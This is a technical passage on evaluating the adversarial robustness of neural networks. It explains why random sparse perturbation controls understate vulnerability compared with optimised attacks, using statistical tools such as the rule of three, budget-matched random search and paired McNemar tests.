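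The random version contains the whole optimised perturbation, so it is not a purely random control. In epoch 13, it succeeded on 21.5% of images, compared with 29.1% for the restored version. The ratio of these rates, 1.4, is little help in estimating how often random pixels would succeed alone. A difference in percentage points suits this design better because it removes the success that both versions get from the original perturbation.

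### Designs and rates

The table gives the range of rates across models and settings. The Song and Jung entry covers GPG with its usual training, and its optimised rate is for the restored version.

| Study | Models | Random changes | Random success | Optimised success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | Four heat-exchanger surrogates | 1 to 10 of 102 inputs, with new values within one standard deviation of the training mean | 0 to 8.7%, almost certainly best-of-50 | 8.6 to 100% | Ratio of 3 to ∞ |
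| Modas and colleagues | Four ImageNet classifiers | The attack's median count per colour channel, with values of 0 or 255 | 9.6 to 18.2%, number of draws unknown | 100% | Ratio of 5.5 to 10.4 |
| Su and colleagues | Three CIFAR-10 classifiers | One pixel, any colour | 15.6 to 49.7%, best-of-N with N uncertain | 63.5 to 72.9% | Ratio of 1.4 to 4.1 |
| Song and Jung | Ten ImageNet classifiers | Random pixels added to an optimised perturbation, with values from the generator | 21.5 to 28.2%, one draw per image | 27.1 to 33.4% | 4.7 to 7.6 points |

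## Why random sparse perturbations usually fail when an optimised one succeeds

A linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, shows why random sparse perturbations usually fail when an optimised one succeeds. When only a few inputs matter, a random draw rarely picks them. When many inputs matter, the changes have to push the output in the same direction, and random changes mostly cancel out.

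### The gap in a linear model

Let the output be f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. A perturbation may change k inputs by at most a each, and it succeeds if it lowers the output by at least the margin. With the right sign, a change of size a to input i lowers the output by a|wᵢ|. The best attack therefore changes the k inputs with the largest |wᵢ| and lowers the output by a times the sum of those k values.

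The random control picks k positions uniformly and changes each by +a or −a with equal probability, so the average change in the output is zero. Each input is picked with probability k/d, so it contributes (k/d)a²wᵢ² to the variance. The cross terms average to zero because the signs are independent. The standard deviation is therefore a·√(k/d)·‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector.

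Suppose d = 102, as in the heat-exchanger surrogates, with k = 3, a = 1 and a margin of 15. Three weights are 10 and the other 99 are 1. The optimised attack changes the three heavy inputs and lowers the output by 30, twice the margin. A random draw changes the output with a standard deviation of only 3.4. It can succeed only if it picks at least two heavy inputs, because one heavy and two light inputs lower the output by at most 12. Of the 171,700 possible supports, 297 contain exactly two heavy inputs and one contains all three. With two heavy inputs, both of their signs must be right, which has a probability of 1/4. With three, all the signs must be right, which has a probability of 1/8, because with one wrong sign the output falls by only 10. The success probability is therefore (297 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/8) / 171,700, or about one in 2,300.

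Random draws reach the margin about 70 times more often than they would under a bell curve with the same standard deviation, because the few draws that include two heavy inputs move the output much further than the rest. The margin is 4.4 standard deviations away, and under a bell curve about one draw in 170,000 would reach it.

Now suppose every weight is 5. The attack lowers the output by exactly 15. Any three inputs can produce this drop, so a random draw needs only three correct signs and succeeds one time in 8.

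Random success can be unlikely even when the weights are equal. With k = 20 and a margin of 100, any twenty inputs will work, but all twenty signs must be right. The probability of that is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. It is this low because even the optimised attack only just reaches the margin. If the margin were 60, sixteen correct signs would be enough, and one random draw in 169 would succeed.

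### Two mixed controls

A fully random control cannot tell rare positions from coordinated signs, since both can push its success rate close to zero. Two mixed controls can. One draws the positions at random and then optimises the values at those positions. The other keeps the positions that the attack found and draws the values at random. In the worked cases, the success rates would be:

| Model | Attack | Random positions, best values | Attack's positions, random signs | Both random |
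|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three weights of 10, 99 of 1 (k = 3, margin 15) | 100% | 0.17% | 12.5% | 0.04% |
| All weights 5 (k = 3, margin 15) | 100% | 100% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| All weights 5 (k = 20, margin 100) | 100% | 100% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |

If choosing the best values at random positions restores the attack's success, harmful positions are common and random perturbations fail because of their values. If it does not, harmful positions are rare, but the values can still matter. In the first row, random signs cut the success rate to an eighth even at the right positions.

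Optimising the values requires a new search for each random set of positions. Moving the attack's values to random positions is a different test, because a change that lowers the output at one position may raise it at another.

### What mixed controls have found

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) chose a random set of input values for each image and used PGD to optimise only those values. Their largest experiment used 10,000 ImageNet images with 150,528 values each, and limited the change to each value to ε. The success rate fell significantly only when the attack controlled less than about 10% of the values.

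Godfrey and colleagues plotted success against ε times the share of values that the attack could change, and the curves for different set sizes almost coincided. An attacker who controls a tenth of the values therefore needs about ten times the amplitude to succeed as often. The linear model predicts the same, because changing k random inputs by ε, each with the best sign, lowers the output by ε·k times the average |wᵢ|. When they limited the perturbation's Euclidean length instead, success depended on ε times the square root of the share.

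For this network, random positions work well if there are thousands of them. But 10% of the inputs is about 15,000 values, far more than a sparse attack changes. With only three values, the rule would require 50,000 times the amplitude of a dense attack, which usually exceeds the valid pixel range. An average over all weights is also a poor guide to the effect of three randomly chosen values. Even the random pixels that Song and Jung added, which made up several per cent of each image, had little effect.

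*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports a test of single-pixel changes partway through a search that had already changed k pixels. The researchers changed one more pixel at a random position, setting each colour channel to its minimum or maximum either at random or according to the sign of the gradient, and checked whether this brought the image closer to misclassification. On CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers, using the gradient helped 1.3 to 3.0 times as often as choosing at random. On ImageNet models, it helped 1.06 to 1.22 times as often. On two models trained against Sparse-PGD, it helped only 0.84 to 0.90 times as often.

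These ratios probably understate what optimised values could achieve. Three channels with two settings each give eight possible colours. The colour chosen using the gradient was the best of the eight in only 26 to 36% of cases on the RobustBench CIFAR-10 models and 15 to 23% on ImageNet, compared with 12.5% by chance. The test also counts small improvements rather than misclassifications.

A calculation in the same paper isolates the effect of rare positions. Suppose 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful, and an attack may change 20 pixels and needs 10 helpful ones. Even with the best value at every pixel, a random set of 20 succeeds at most about once in 70 million draws. A search that also proposes pixels at random, but keeps each swap that helps, needs about 300 steps, because it can collect the helpful pixels one at a time while the random control has to find ten in a single draw.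 The calculation assumes that the effects of separate pixels add up. This held well in the networks tested, where the effect of swapping two pixels had a correlation of 0.95 to 1.00 with the sum of the two separate effects.

None of these studies kept an attack's positions and randomised only the values. For POD-DeepONet, however, the random success rates of Roy and colleagues let us estimate how often a random value at the right position would cause a failure, because only one of the model's 102 inputs matters much. In 50 draws of k inputs, that input comes up 50k/102 times on average, or about 0.5 times at k = 1 and 4.9 times at k = 10. If the published rates are best-of-50 rates, dividing them by these averages gives an estimate of 1.3 to 1.8% across the four values of k, compared with 24.5 to 29.6% for the attack.

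At k = 1, choosing the position at random therefore lowers the success rate by a factor of 102, and choosing the value at random lowers it by a further factor of roughly 19. A random value often moves the input the wrong way or not far enough. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 2 failing test inputs at k = 1 and 27 at k = 10.

### Random directions and random subspaces

*Robustness of classifiers* gives the rule that random noise must be about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial change. The reason is geometric. Suppose a flat decision boundary lies at distance r from the input, so the shortest route to it is a perpendicular step of length r. A step in another direction moves toward the boundary by only its length times the cosine of its angle to the perpendicular. In d dimensions, that cosine is typically about 1/√d for a random direction, so the step must be about r√d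 long to reach the boundary. With d = 102, that is about ten times the shortest distance.

The paper also covers attacks that search for the best direction within a random m-dimensional subspace. Such a subspace contains on average a fraction m/d of the perpendicular's squared length, so the best direction in it has a cosine of about √(m/d) with the perpendicular, and the attacker needs a step of about r√(d/m). If m is 1% of d, the perturbation only has to be about ten times as long as the worst-case one.

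The researchers tested this formula on four image networks with 1,000 samples each. For subspaces from the full d dimensions down to d/100, the average perturbation length that caused a misclassification was 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted length. The formula also holds approximately for curved boundaries, but the smaller the subspace, the flatter the boundary has to be.

A sparse control with random positions and optimised values also searches a subspace, but one spanned by coordinate axes. The proof for random subspaces relies on a random rotation that makes all directions equally likely, and choosing coordinates at random doesn't provide one. The share of the squared weights in a random set of k inputs averages k/d but can vary widely from set to set.

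If all weights are equal, every set of k inputs captures exactly k/d of the squared weights, and the factor √(d/k) is exact. In the model with three heavy weights, 91% of three-input sets contain no heavy input and capture only 0.75% of the squared weights. The attacker then needs a perturbation 11.5 times as long as the worst case, rather than the √(102/3) = 5.8 times given by the formula for random subspaces. With the one set that contains all three heavy inputs, 1.15 times is enough. The formula therefore underestimates the length needed for a typical sparse draw in this model and overestimates it for the best one.

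### From errors in noise to the nearest failure

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same geometry to estimate the distance to the boundary from a model's error rate in noise. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every input moves a point towards or away from a flat boundary by a normally distributed amount, also with standard deviation σ. The number of inputs makes no difference. If a share μ of noisy copies crosses the boundary, the distance to it is

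distance = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share μ of the area to its left.

With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, the boundary is 0.23 away. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, the noise has a typical length of 5.54, about 24 times that distance. Even if only one noisy copy in a million failed, the boundary would be 0.48 away, still much closer than the noisy copies.

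Ford and colleagues checked the relation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks by finding the noise level that gave a 1% error rate and searching for the nearest error with PGD. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the flat-boundary prediction. An adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. In one ImageNet example, 0.1% of noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle", which implies a distance of 0.246 to the boundary with that class. An attack aimed at that class found an error at 0.189, while an attack that accepted any wrong class found one at 0.024.

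A related result, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for error regions of any shape. It bounds the median distance to the nearest error, measured from the noisy copies rather than the original image, by −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ).

Both results are for Gaussian noise added to every input. The effect of a sparse random perturbation can be far from normally distributed, as in the model with three heavy weights, so a tester cannot use the formula to calculate a distance from a sparse random success rate.

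### The effective perturbation dimension

Roy and colleagues describe how a model's sensitivity is spread over its inputs with a single number, the effective perturbation dimension. Let sᵢ be the sensitivity of the model to input i: the Euclidean length of the change in the whole predicted field, per unit of a very small change to that input. Then

d_eff = (s₁ + … + s_d)² / (s₁² + … + s_d²).

If n inputs share all the sensitivity equally, d_eff is n, so it is 1 when a single input has all of it. The average d_eff over 50 test inputs is 1.02 for POD-DeepONet, 4.35 for S-DeepONet, 31.3 for NOMAD and 31.9 for MIMONet.

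One of their theorems links d_eff to single-input attacks by showing that the largest sensitivity is at least ‖s‖/√d_eff, where ‖s‖ is the Euclidean length of the list of sensitivities. This holds because replacing one factor in each sᵢ² with the largest sensitivity cannot decrease the sum, so the largest sensitivity times the sum of all sᵢ is at least the sum of all sᵢ². A low d_eff therefore guarantees that one input's sensitivity is a large share of ‖s‖, at least 99% for POD-DeepONet and 48% for S-DeepONet. For the other two surrogates, the theorem guarantees only 18%.

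In a second theorem, the error of the best k-sparse attack is the product of a magnitude and a concentration. The magnitude is a‖s‖ divided by the length of the clean prediction. The concentration is the share of ‖s‖ from the k most sensitive inputs, computed from squared sensitivities. The theorem assumes that the model is linear near the input and that different inputs change the field in orthogonal patterns. Orthogonality makes the squared errors add up regardless of the signs of the changes, so the theorem leaves out any gain from coordinating signs, and the attack's whole advantage in it comes from the choice of positions.

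Under the same assumptions, the best single change causes an error at least √(d/d_eff) times the root-mean-square error from a random change of the same size. This factor is 10 for POD-DeepONet, 4.8 for S-DeepONet and 1.8 for the other two models. One might therefore expect random perturbations to do worst on the models with the lowest d_eff.

The published rates show the opposite pattern. At k = 3, 5 and 10, the random control succeeded most often on POD-DeepONet and S-DeepONet, the two models with low d_eff. At k = 1, at most two test inputs failed on any model, which is too few to compare the models.

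The failure margin and the repeated draws can explain this. When one input has nearly all the sensitivity, most draws do almost nothing, but a few cause large errors, and 50 draws give many chances to hit that input. When sensitivity is spread out, many draws cause moderate errors that stay below the 30% failure margin. Consistent with this, the average random errors at k = 10 are similar across the four models, while the success rates differ about fourteenfold. But four models, two with almost the same d_eff, are too few to establish a general rule.

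Sensitivity can also be concentrated in a few inputs when d_eff is high. The linear model with three heavy weights has a d_eff of 42, although an attack on it needs to change only the three heavy inputs. A model with two inputs that are each 14.5 times as sensitive as its other hundred has a d_eff of 32, about the value for MIMONet and NOMAD. Such a profile would fit the attacks on these two surrogates, because every successful single-input attack changed the inlet velocity or the inlet temperature. Roy and colleagues attribute the moderate success of these attacks to the fact that one change reaches only about 1/32 of the sensitive subspace. That explanation applies better to a random draw than to an attack that selects its input.

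Roy and colleagues acknowledge that d_eff alone does not predict attack success, so they combine it with the average sensitivity per input. The average is 0.0003 for POD-DeepONet and 0.0023 for MIMONet, and they cite the low value to explain why POD-DeepONet is not the most vulnerable surrogate. But averaging over 102 inputs can obscure a single sensitive one. If one input accounts for almost all of POD-DeepONet's sensitivity, its own value is about 102 × 0.0003, or 0.03. Combining the averages with d_eff gives a total sensitivity ‖s‖ of about 0.03 for POD-DeepONet and 0.04 for each of the other three surrogates, a much smaller difference than the one between the averages.

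Another table in the paper labels the same figures as ‖s‖. If that label is correct, POD-DeepONet would be far less sensitive than MIMONet, and its largest sensitivity would also be lower. That is hard to reconcile with the single-input attacks, which succeeded more often on POD-DeepONet than on any other surrogate. If the figures are averages instead, POD-DeepONet's single sensitive input and capped error explain why further changes add so little, and low sensitivity does not.

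## What a near-zero random success rate does and does not establish

In the heat-exchanger study, the random control never succeeded on NOMAD at k = 1 or k = 3. Its true success rate could still be above zero, and the fewer the trials, the higher that rate could plausibly be. Even a low rate could explain an attack's success if the attack gets many tries.

### The rule of three

Suppose each trial succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Then n trials produce no success with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make an empty record very unlikely, so an empty record counts against large values of p. The usual cut-off is 5%, and the largest p that survives it solves

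(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

If n independent trials produce no success, the true success rate could still be as high as p at 95% confidence, where (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

Doctors use the rule for complications they have not yet seen. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons for series of more than 30 operations. At n = 30 it gives a limit of 10%, while the exact limit is 9.5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* points out that a different confidence level changes only the constant. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

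NOMAD had no failures on 310 test inputs, which puts an upper limit of just under 1% on its best-of-50 rate over all operating conditions, tested or not. MIMONet failed on one input in 310 at each of k = 1, 3 and 5, which allows a true rate of up to 1.5%. The difference between 0.0% and 0.3% is therefore no evidence that NOMAD is more robust than MIMONet.

The published figures are almost certainly best-of-50 rates. If so, zero failing inputs also means zero successes in 15,500 draws, and the rule gives an upper limit of 0.019%, or about one success in 5,200 draws. This second limit applies to the average per-draw rate on those 310 inputs. It holds even if some inputs are more fragile than others, because for a given average rate, differences between inputs only make zero successes less likely.

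### Why draws on one test input say little about others

The limit of 0.019% does not carry over to new operating conditions. If a surrogate fails under every random perturbation in 1% of conditions and never fails in the rest, a sample of 310 test inputs has a 4.4% chance (0.99³¹⁰) of missing all the fragile conditions. In that case the tester records 0 successes in 15,500 draws, although the per-draw rate over all conditions is 1%, about fifty times the limit. Making 5,000 draws per input instead of 50 would not help, since the extra draws would all fall on robust inputs.

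For a statement about new conditions, the number of trials is therefore 310. To get a tighter limit, a tester should run the model on new test inputs. With one draw on each of 15,500 different inputs, no successes would support the 0.019% limit for the whole range of conditions.

Testing more inputs in the heat-exchanger study would have taken little computing time. Roy and colleagues measure failure against the surrogate's own clean prediction, so a new test input doesn't need a simulation, which would take 45 to 90 minutes. Each input is defined by three numbers (inlet velocity, inlet temperature and peak heat flux), and its clean prediction takes about two milliseconds.

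More draws per input give a better estimate of the success rate on that particular input. If 50 draws on one input all fail, the per-draw success rate on that input could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. The control therefore cannot certify any single operating condition, even when its overall success rate is zero.

### How the number of tries changes the result

If each random draw succeeds with probability p, at least one of N draws succeeds with probability

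1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If the per-draw success rate p is 3/15,500, the highest value consistent with the NOMAD result, the chance of at least one success is about 1% in 50 draws and 69% in 6,000. Observing no successes is therefore compatible with a model that almost never fails in a short random search but usually fails in a long one.

The 69% is an upper limit and should not be used as a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cautions that upper 95% limits can mislead when used in further predictions. A Bayesian calculation instead averages over all possible values of p. If every value of p was equally plausible beforehand, then after 15,500 draws without a success, the chance of at least one success in the next 6,000 is 28%. Jeffreys' prior, another standard prior meant to be neutral, gives 15%. The paper also notes that supposedly neutral priors can disagree, and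 it recommends using whatever is known about the problem.

### The evaluation budgets in the heat-exchanger study

The attack runs the model at most 6,000 times per test input at k = 1. This maximum grows in proportion to k, while the control always has 50 draws. For each budget, the table gives the probability that purely random draws pick one given set of k inputs at least once, whatever values they assign.

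| k | Candidates per generation | Maximum model runs per test input | Chance with 50 random draws | Chance with the attack's budget, drawn at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 6,000 | 39% | Almost certain |
| 3 | 120 | 18,000 | 0.03% | 10% |
| 5 | 200 | 30,000 | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 2,800 |
| 10 | 400 | 60,000 | 1 in 430 billion | 1 in 360 million |

The attack often stops earlier, either after 30 generations without improvement or once the candidates' errors have converged. For k up to 5, it typically stops after 80 to 120 generations. At k = 1, that is 3,200 to 4,800 model runs, still 64 to 96 times the control's 50.

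At k = 1, the attack's first generation has 40 candidates, nearly as many as the control's whole budget. The attack uses feedback only in later generations. It places the first 40 candidates by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each range into 40 equal strips and puts one candidate in each, so they cover the range more evenly than independent draws would.

Suppose a model fails only if a particular one of its 102 input features takes a value in a given 5% of its range. A random change to one feature hits this target with probability 1/102 × 1/20, or one in 2,040. Fifty draws hit it at least once only 2.4% of the time, so the model would seem almost never to fail in a control with 50 draws. But a random search with the attack's budget of 6,000 draws would break it on about 95% of examples.

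At k = 1, successful attacks on three of the four surrogates always changed the inlet velocity or temperature. On 37% of test inputs, 50 random draws change neither variable.

A tester could replace the random control at k = 1 with a nearly complete scan. Trying 41 evenly spaced values at each of the 102 positions takes 4,182 runs, fewer than the attack's maximum. Roy and colleagues report that, for changes of one standard deviation, a straight-line approximation of each surrogate is accurate to within 8%. If that holds over the whole replacement range, the worst value for an input is usually at one end of the range, so testing both ends at each position, 204 runs in total, is enough. Such a scan uses no feedback but should find nearly every failure the attack finds. The gap between attack and control at k = 1 is therefore probably due more to the control's small number of runs than to the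 attack's use of feedback.

*Missing data as data* makes the general statistical point that a count of zero does not prove that something is absent, but becomes stronger evidence as the sample approaches the whole population. A scan can cover nearly the whole population at k = 1, but at k = 3 the same grid would need about 12 billion runs per test input.

For larger k, the table can understate a random search's chance of success, because an attack rarely needs one exact set of inputs. Suppose only three of the ten inputs changed at k = 10 matter. A random set of ten contains all three with probability 0.07%, so 60,000 random draws would include them about 42 times. If each of the three must also take a value in a given fifth of its range, the search has a 28% chance of success. The benefit of a larger budget therefore depends on how many harmful combinations exist, which cannot be determined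 from 50 draws.

### Sparse-RS: random proposals with feedback

A search that proposes every change at random can still be a powerful attack if it keeps the changes that help. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) describes such an attack. The attack starts with the kind of perturbation a random control would use, in which k pixels are chosen at random and each of their colour channels is set at random to its minimum or maximum.

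Each further step replaces some of these pixels with other randomly chosen ones, gives the new pixels random extreme colours, and runs the model once on the result. If the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class has shrunk, the search keeps the change. Otherwise it returns to the previous set. The search replaces fewer pixels per step as it proceeds. The attack uses no gradients, and its only feedback is one comparison per model run.

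Croce and colleagues tested Sparse-RS on ImageNet with at most 10,000 model runs per image. When it changed 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the image, VGG-16 misclassified 98.2% of images and ResNet-50 misclassified 95.8%. A sparse gradient attack with full access to the networks reached 87.0% and 81.2%. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS succeeded on every image that VGG-16 had originally classified correctly, using a mean of 171 runs and a median of 25. Half of the images therefore took at most 25 runs, which gave the search little feedback to use, and a control with 50 random draws might well have succeeded on many of those images.

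Croce and colleagues analyse a linear model that shows how much the feedback helps. The model has d binary inputs, and the attacker looks for the k whose flipping does the most harm. Suppose the search exchanges one input at a time and already has i of the best k. An exchange makes progress if it removes one of the k − i wrong inputs, with probability (k − i)/k, and adds one of the k − i missing ones, with probability (k − i)/(d − k). The search keeps every such exchange and rejects any that would undo it.

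With d = 102 and k = 3, the three steps take 33, 74 and 297 runs on average, or 404 in total. A search that draws a fresh set every time needs 171,700 runs on average to find the same three inputs. With k = 10, the stepwise search takes about 1,400 runs and the search with fresh draws takes about 21 trillion.

The analysis assumes an attack must find the best possible set, but a real attack can usually stop well before that. Croce and colleagues also analyze the case where any k of the m most harmful inputs are enough, and the expected number of runs falls quickly as m grows.

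An attack with a large budget can also give a misleadingly low success rate if it searches poorly. Croce and colleagues attacked ABS and Binary ABS, two digit classifiers with a reputation for robustness, and allowed changes to 12 pixels. An earlier attack, CornerSearch, used 50,000 model runs per image and produced error rates of 29% and 28%. Sparse-RS, with five attempts of 10,000 runs each, raised them to 55% and 51%. CornerSearch is an optimised attack and still missed about half of the vulnerable images, so 50 random draws are very weak evidence that a model is safe.

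### A random search with the attack's budget

An attack tries more perturbations than the usual 50-draw random control, and it uses the results to choose later ones. To separate these two advantages, a random search can draw as many perturbations as the attack evaluates, without using the model's output until the end. Any success beyond that of the 50-draw control comes from the extra tries. The remaining gap between the random search and the attack comes mostly from feedback, although an attack may also start from a more favourable distribution of values.

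The S-DeepONet results at k = 3 show why the published rates cannot replace this test. The attack succeeded on 94.5% of test inputs, and the control, with 50 random draws per input, succeeded on 3 of 310. If all inputs are equally fragile, the control's success rate is 0.019% per draw, and a random search with 18,000 draws per input would succeed on 97% of inputs, slightly more than the attack. If instead three inputs are unusually fragile and the rest never fail under random changes, the longer search would still succeed on only 1%. The actual rate for the longer search is probably between these two values, but the published data are not enough to estimate it.

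The zero for NOMAD at k = 1 is no more informative. The attack succeeded on 8.6% of inputs, or about 27 of 310. Suppose each of these 27 has a per-draw rate of 0.05% and the rest have a rate of zero. At 50 draws per input, the control makes 1,350 draws on the 27 inputs and has an even chance of finding nothing. A random search with 6,000 draws per input would break 95% of them.

Matching the attack's budget is practical here. At the surrogates' reported speeds of 1.5 to 2.3 milliseconds per prediction, random searches with the attack's maximum budget would take about 76 hours for all four models and all four values of k, while the attacks themselves took about 180 GPU-hours. At k = 1 alone, a matched search would take roughly an hour per surrogate.

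The tester should also record the draw on which each input first fails. One long search then gives the best-of-N rate for every smaller N, and the tester can plot success against the number of model runs for both the random search and the attack. If the random search's curve is still rising at the end, its final value depends mainly on when the tester stopped.

### Estimating rates that ordinary sampling misses

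Even a very long random search can miss failures that exist. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, tested a small network that predicts from six inputs whether two cars will collide. The network came with 500 properties for verification, each a claim about how the network behaves in some region of inputs. Formal verification had proved that 172 of them have counterexamples. The researchers drew ten billion random samples per property and found no counterexample for 8 of the 172.

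Webb and colleagues found counterexamples for all 172 with adaptive multilevel splitting, a method for estimating the probability of rare events. It replaces one very unlikely step with a chain of moderately unlikely ones. Applied to one test input of a heat-exchanger surrogate, it would work as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 random sparse perturbations and find the error that the worst tenth exceed, say 8%.
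2. Discard the other 900 and copy the remaining 100 until there are 1,000 again.
3. Change each copy at random many times, rejecting any change that takes its error below 8%. The copies spread out over the perturbations that exceed 8%, in the same proportions as in the original distribution.
4. Find the error that the worst tenth of the new set exceed, and repeat until the level reaches the margin.

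If the levels are 8, 15 and 22%, and 40% of the last set exceed the 30% margin, the estimated per-draw rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04%. The method also produces examples of harmful perturbations.

Splitting uses the model's output to decide which perturbations to keep, so it is not a random control, but it estimates the success rate a random control would have if run for long enough. For a rate of 0.04%, direct sampling is simpler, since 7,500 draws have a 95% chance of including a success. In their main experiment, Webb and colleagues used 10,000 samples and changed each one 1,000 times at every level, or ten million model runs per level. Splitting is more efficient for much smaller rates, because each tenfold drop in the rate adds only one level, while direct sampling needs ten times as many draws. For the collision network, a typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared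 with about 3 minutes for ten billion direct samples.

Because the true probability may be exactly zero, Webb and colleagues stop when the running estimate falls below a chosen floor and report zero. In one experiment, the floor was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Splitting also relies on partial progress toward a large error. If two inputs cause a large error together but almost none separately, the intermediate levels do not guide the search toward the combination, and the search may miss it.

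Uesato and colleagues, whom Webb and colleagues cite, apply the same idea to estimate how often reinforcement-learning agents fail. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) applies it to random forests as well as neural networks.

Even a precise estimate gives only the probability of failure under a chosen distribution. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be the wrong one when there is an effective adversary, who needs only one harmful input. That input may lie in a region whose probability is below the floor, or even zero.

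### Random noise, natural faults and attackers

A near-zero random success rate supports the limited claim that perturbations from the tested distribution seldom push the model past the chosen margin on inputs like those in the test set. Whether that is good enough depends on how often such perturbations occur. Suppose a surrogate makes one prediction per second, and one prediction in a thousand arrives with three randomly replaced readings, so that about 86 predictions a day are corrupted. At a per-draw success rate of 0.019%, the surrogate would fail about once every two months. But if the fragile conditions are rare and the 310 test inputs happened to miss them, the rate could be close to 1%, or almost one failure a day.

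The claim also depends on what counts as a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, advises readers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harmful events when it reports none. In the heat-exchanger study, the 30% margin applies to the combined error in the pressure and velocity fields. When attacks on MIMONet at k = 10 exceeded this margin, the pressure error averaged 64.6%, roughly twice the overall error. If random perturbations affect the fields in the same proportions, one that causes an overall error of 18% counts as harmless even though the pressure is wrong by about a third.

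Random sparse noise is a poor model of many natural faults because it changes each input independently. In the earlier linear model, where twenty equal changes must all push the same way, independent random signs make the model fail about once in a million draws. If the twenty readings share a reference voltage that is off by the same amount in a random direction, they all move together and the model fails half the time. In the heat exchanger, an error in the scale of the heat-flux profile would shift nearly all of its 100 values at once, which a control that changes at most ten inputs can never do.

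Drift also differs from the control because it affects the same sensor every time. At k = 1, the control changes one of 102 inputs at random, so it tests each input in only about 1% of draws. For POD-DeepONet, the estimated success rate is 0.013% across all draws, but about 1.3% among draws that change the one sensitive input. The second figure is more relevant to an operator who knows that this sensor is unreliable. Even that figure assumes the reading jumps to a random value, whereas drift moves steadily in one direction and may eventually reach the most harmful part of the range.

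The control also leaves out readings outside its amplitude bound. It draws replacement velocities between 4.25 and 4.77 metres per second, although the surrogates' operating range is 4.0 to 5.0. A velocity sensor stuck at 4.9 would send a valid reading that the control never includes. A dead sensor's reading of zero would be about 17 standard deviations below the training mean. Roy and colleagues mention sensor drift and calibration errors as dangers in operation, but their random baseline does not test for either. Testing for them would require perturbations modelled on fault records, with realistic sizes, durations and correlations between sensors.

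A low random success rate at one k or amplitude is weak evidence of a low rate at others. On S-DeepONet, the number of inputs that failed under random changes rose from 1 at k = 1 to 27 at k = 10. The effect of amplitude can be less obvious. Webb and colleagues tracked a digit classifier during training meant to protect it against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Its robustness to random changes of up to 0.2 also improved, but its robustness to changes of up to 0.3 began to decline after about 20 rounds of training.

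A near-zero random success rate does not show robustness to an optimised attack. On NOMAD at k = 3, the random control never succeeded, but the optimised attack succeeded on 22.6% of the test inputs.

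## How to read the ratio of attack success to random success

The attack-to-random ratio is the optimised attack's success rate divided by that of the random control. On MIMONet at k = 1, Roy and colleagues report success rates of 9.4% for the attack and 0.3% for the control, a ratio of 29. On S-DeepONet at k = 3, the ratio is 98. Both ratios are based on very few successes by the random control, one test input out of 310 for MIMONet and three for S-DeepONet.

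### How few failures a ratio can rest on

Suppose MIMONet's true random success rate is 1 in 310. A new sample of 310 test inputs would then contain no random successes 37% of the time, one 37% of the time, and two or more 26% of the time. If the attack result stayed the same, the ratio in these three cases would be infinite, 29, and at most 14.5, even though the model had not changed.

The usual confidence interval is calculated for the logarithm of the ratio, because the ratio itself has a lopsided distribution. If the attack succeeds on a of n inputs and the control on r of m, the approximate 95% limits are

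ln(ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/a − 1/n + 1/r − 1/m).

For MIMONet, a is 29, r is 1, and n and m are both 310. The term 1/r equals 1, and the other three together add 0.03. The limits are 29 / 7.3 and 29 × 7.3, or about 4 and 212. For S-DeepONet, with 293 attack successes and 3 random ones, the limits are 32 and 301.

The attack's success count has little effect on the limits for the ratio. The published interval for MIMONet's attack rate fits 20 successes on 213 inputs better than 29 on 310, but using 20 and 213 only moves the limits to 3.9 and 215.

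The formula assumes that the logarithm of the ratio is roughly normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when r is 1. It also treats the attack and the control as independent samples, although both use the same test inputs.

### Paired counts

A paired analysis sorts the test inputs into four groups: those broken by both methods, by only the attack, by only the control, and by neither. The attack can use any perturbation that the control can draw, so a perfect attack would leave the control-only group empty. If that group is empty, a ratio of 29 means that the control breaks one in 29 of the inputs that the attack breaks.

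This gives an exact interval. If one of 29 attackable inputs fails under random changes, the true share is between 0.09% and 17.8% at 95% confidence, so the ratio is between 5.6 and about 1,150. For S-DeepONet, 3 of 293 attackable inputs fail, so the ratio is between 34 and about 470. The lower limits are close to those from the logarithmic formula, but the upper limits are far higher. With so few random failures, the data are enough to establish that the ratio is large, but not to estimate it precisely.

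*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares sparse attacks using the exact McNemar test, which checks whether two methods' success rates differ at all. The test considers only the inputs on which exactly one method succeeds. If the methods were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that succeeds on any of these inputs.

Roy and colleagues do not report paired counts, but in the split least favourable to the attack on MIMONet, only the attack would succeed on 29 inputs and only the control on one. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6 times in 100 million. The attack is therefore almost certainly better than the 50-draw control on MIMONet, even though the ratio could be 6 or 1,000.

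### Infinite ratios

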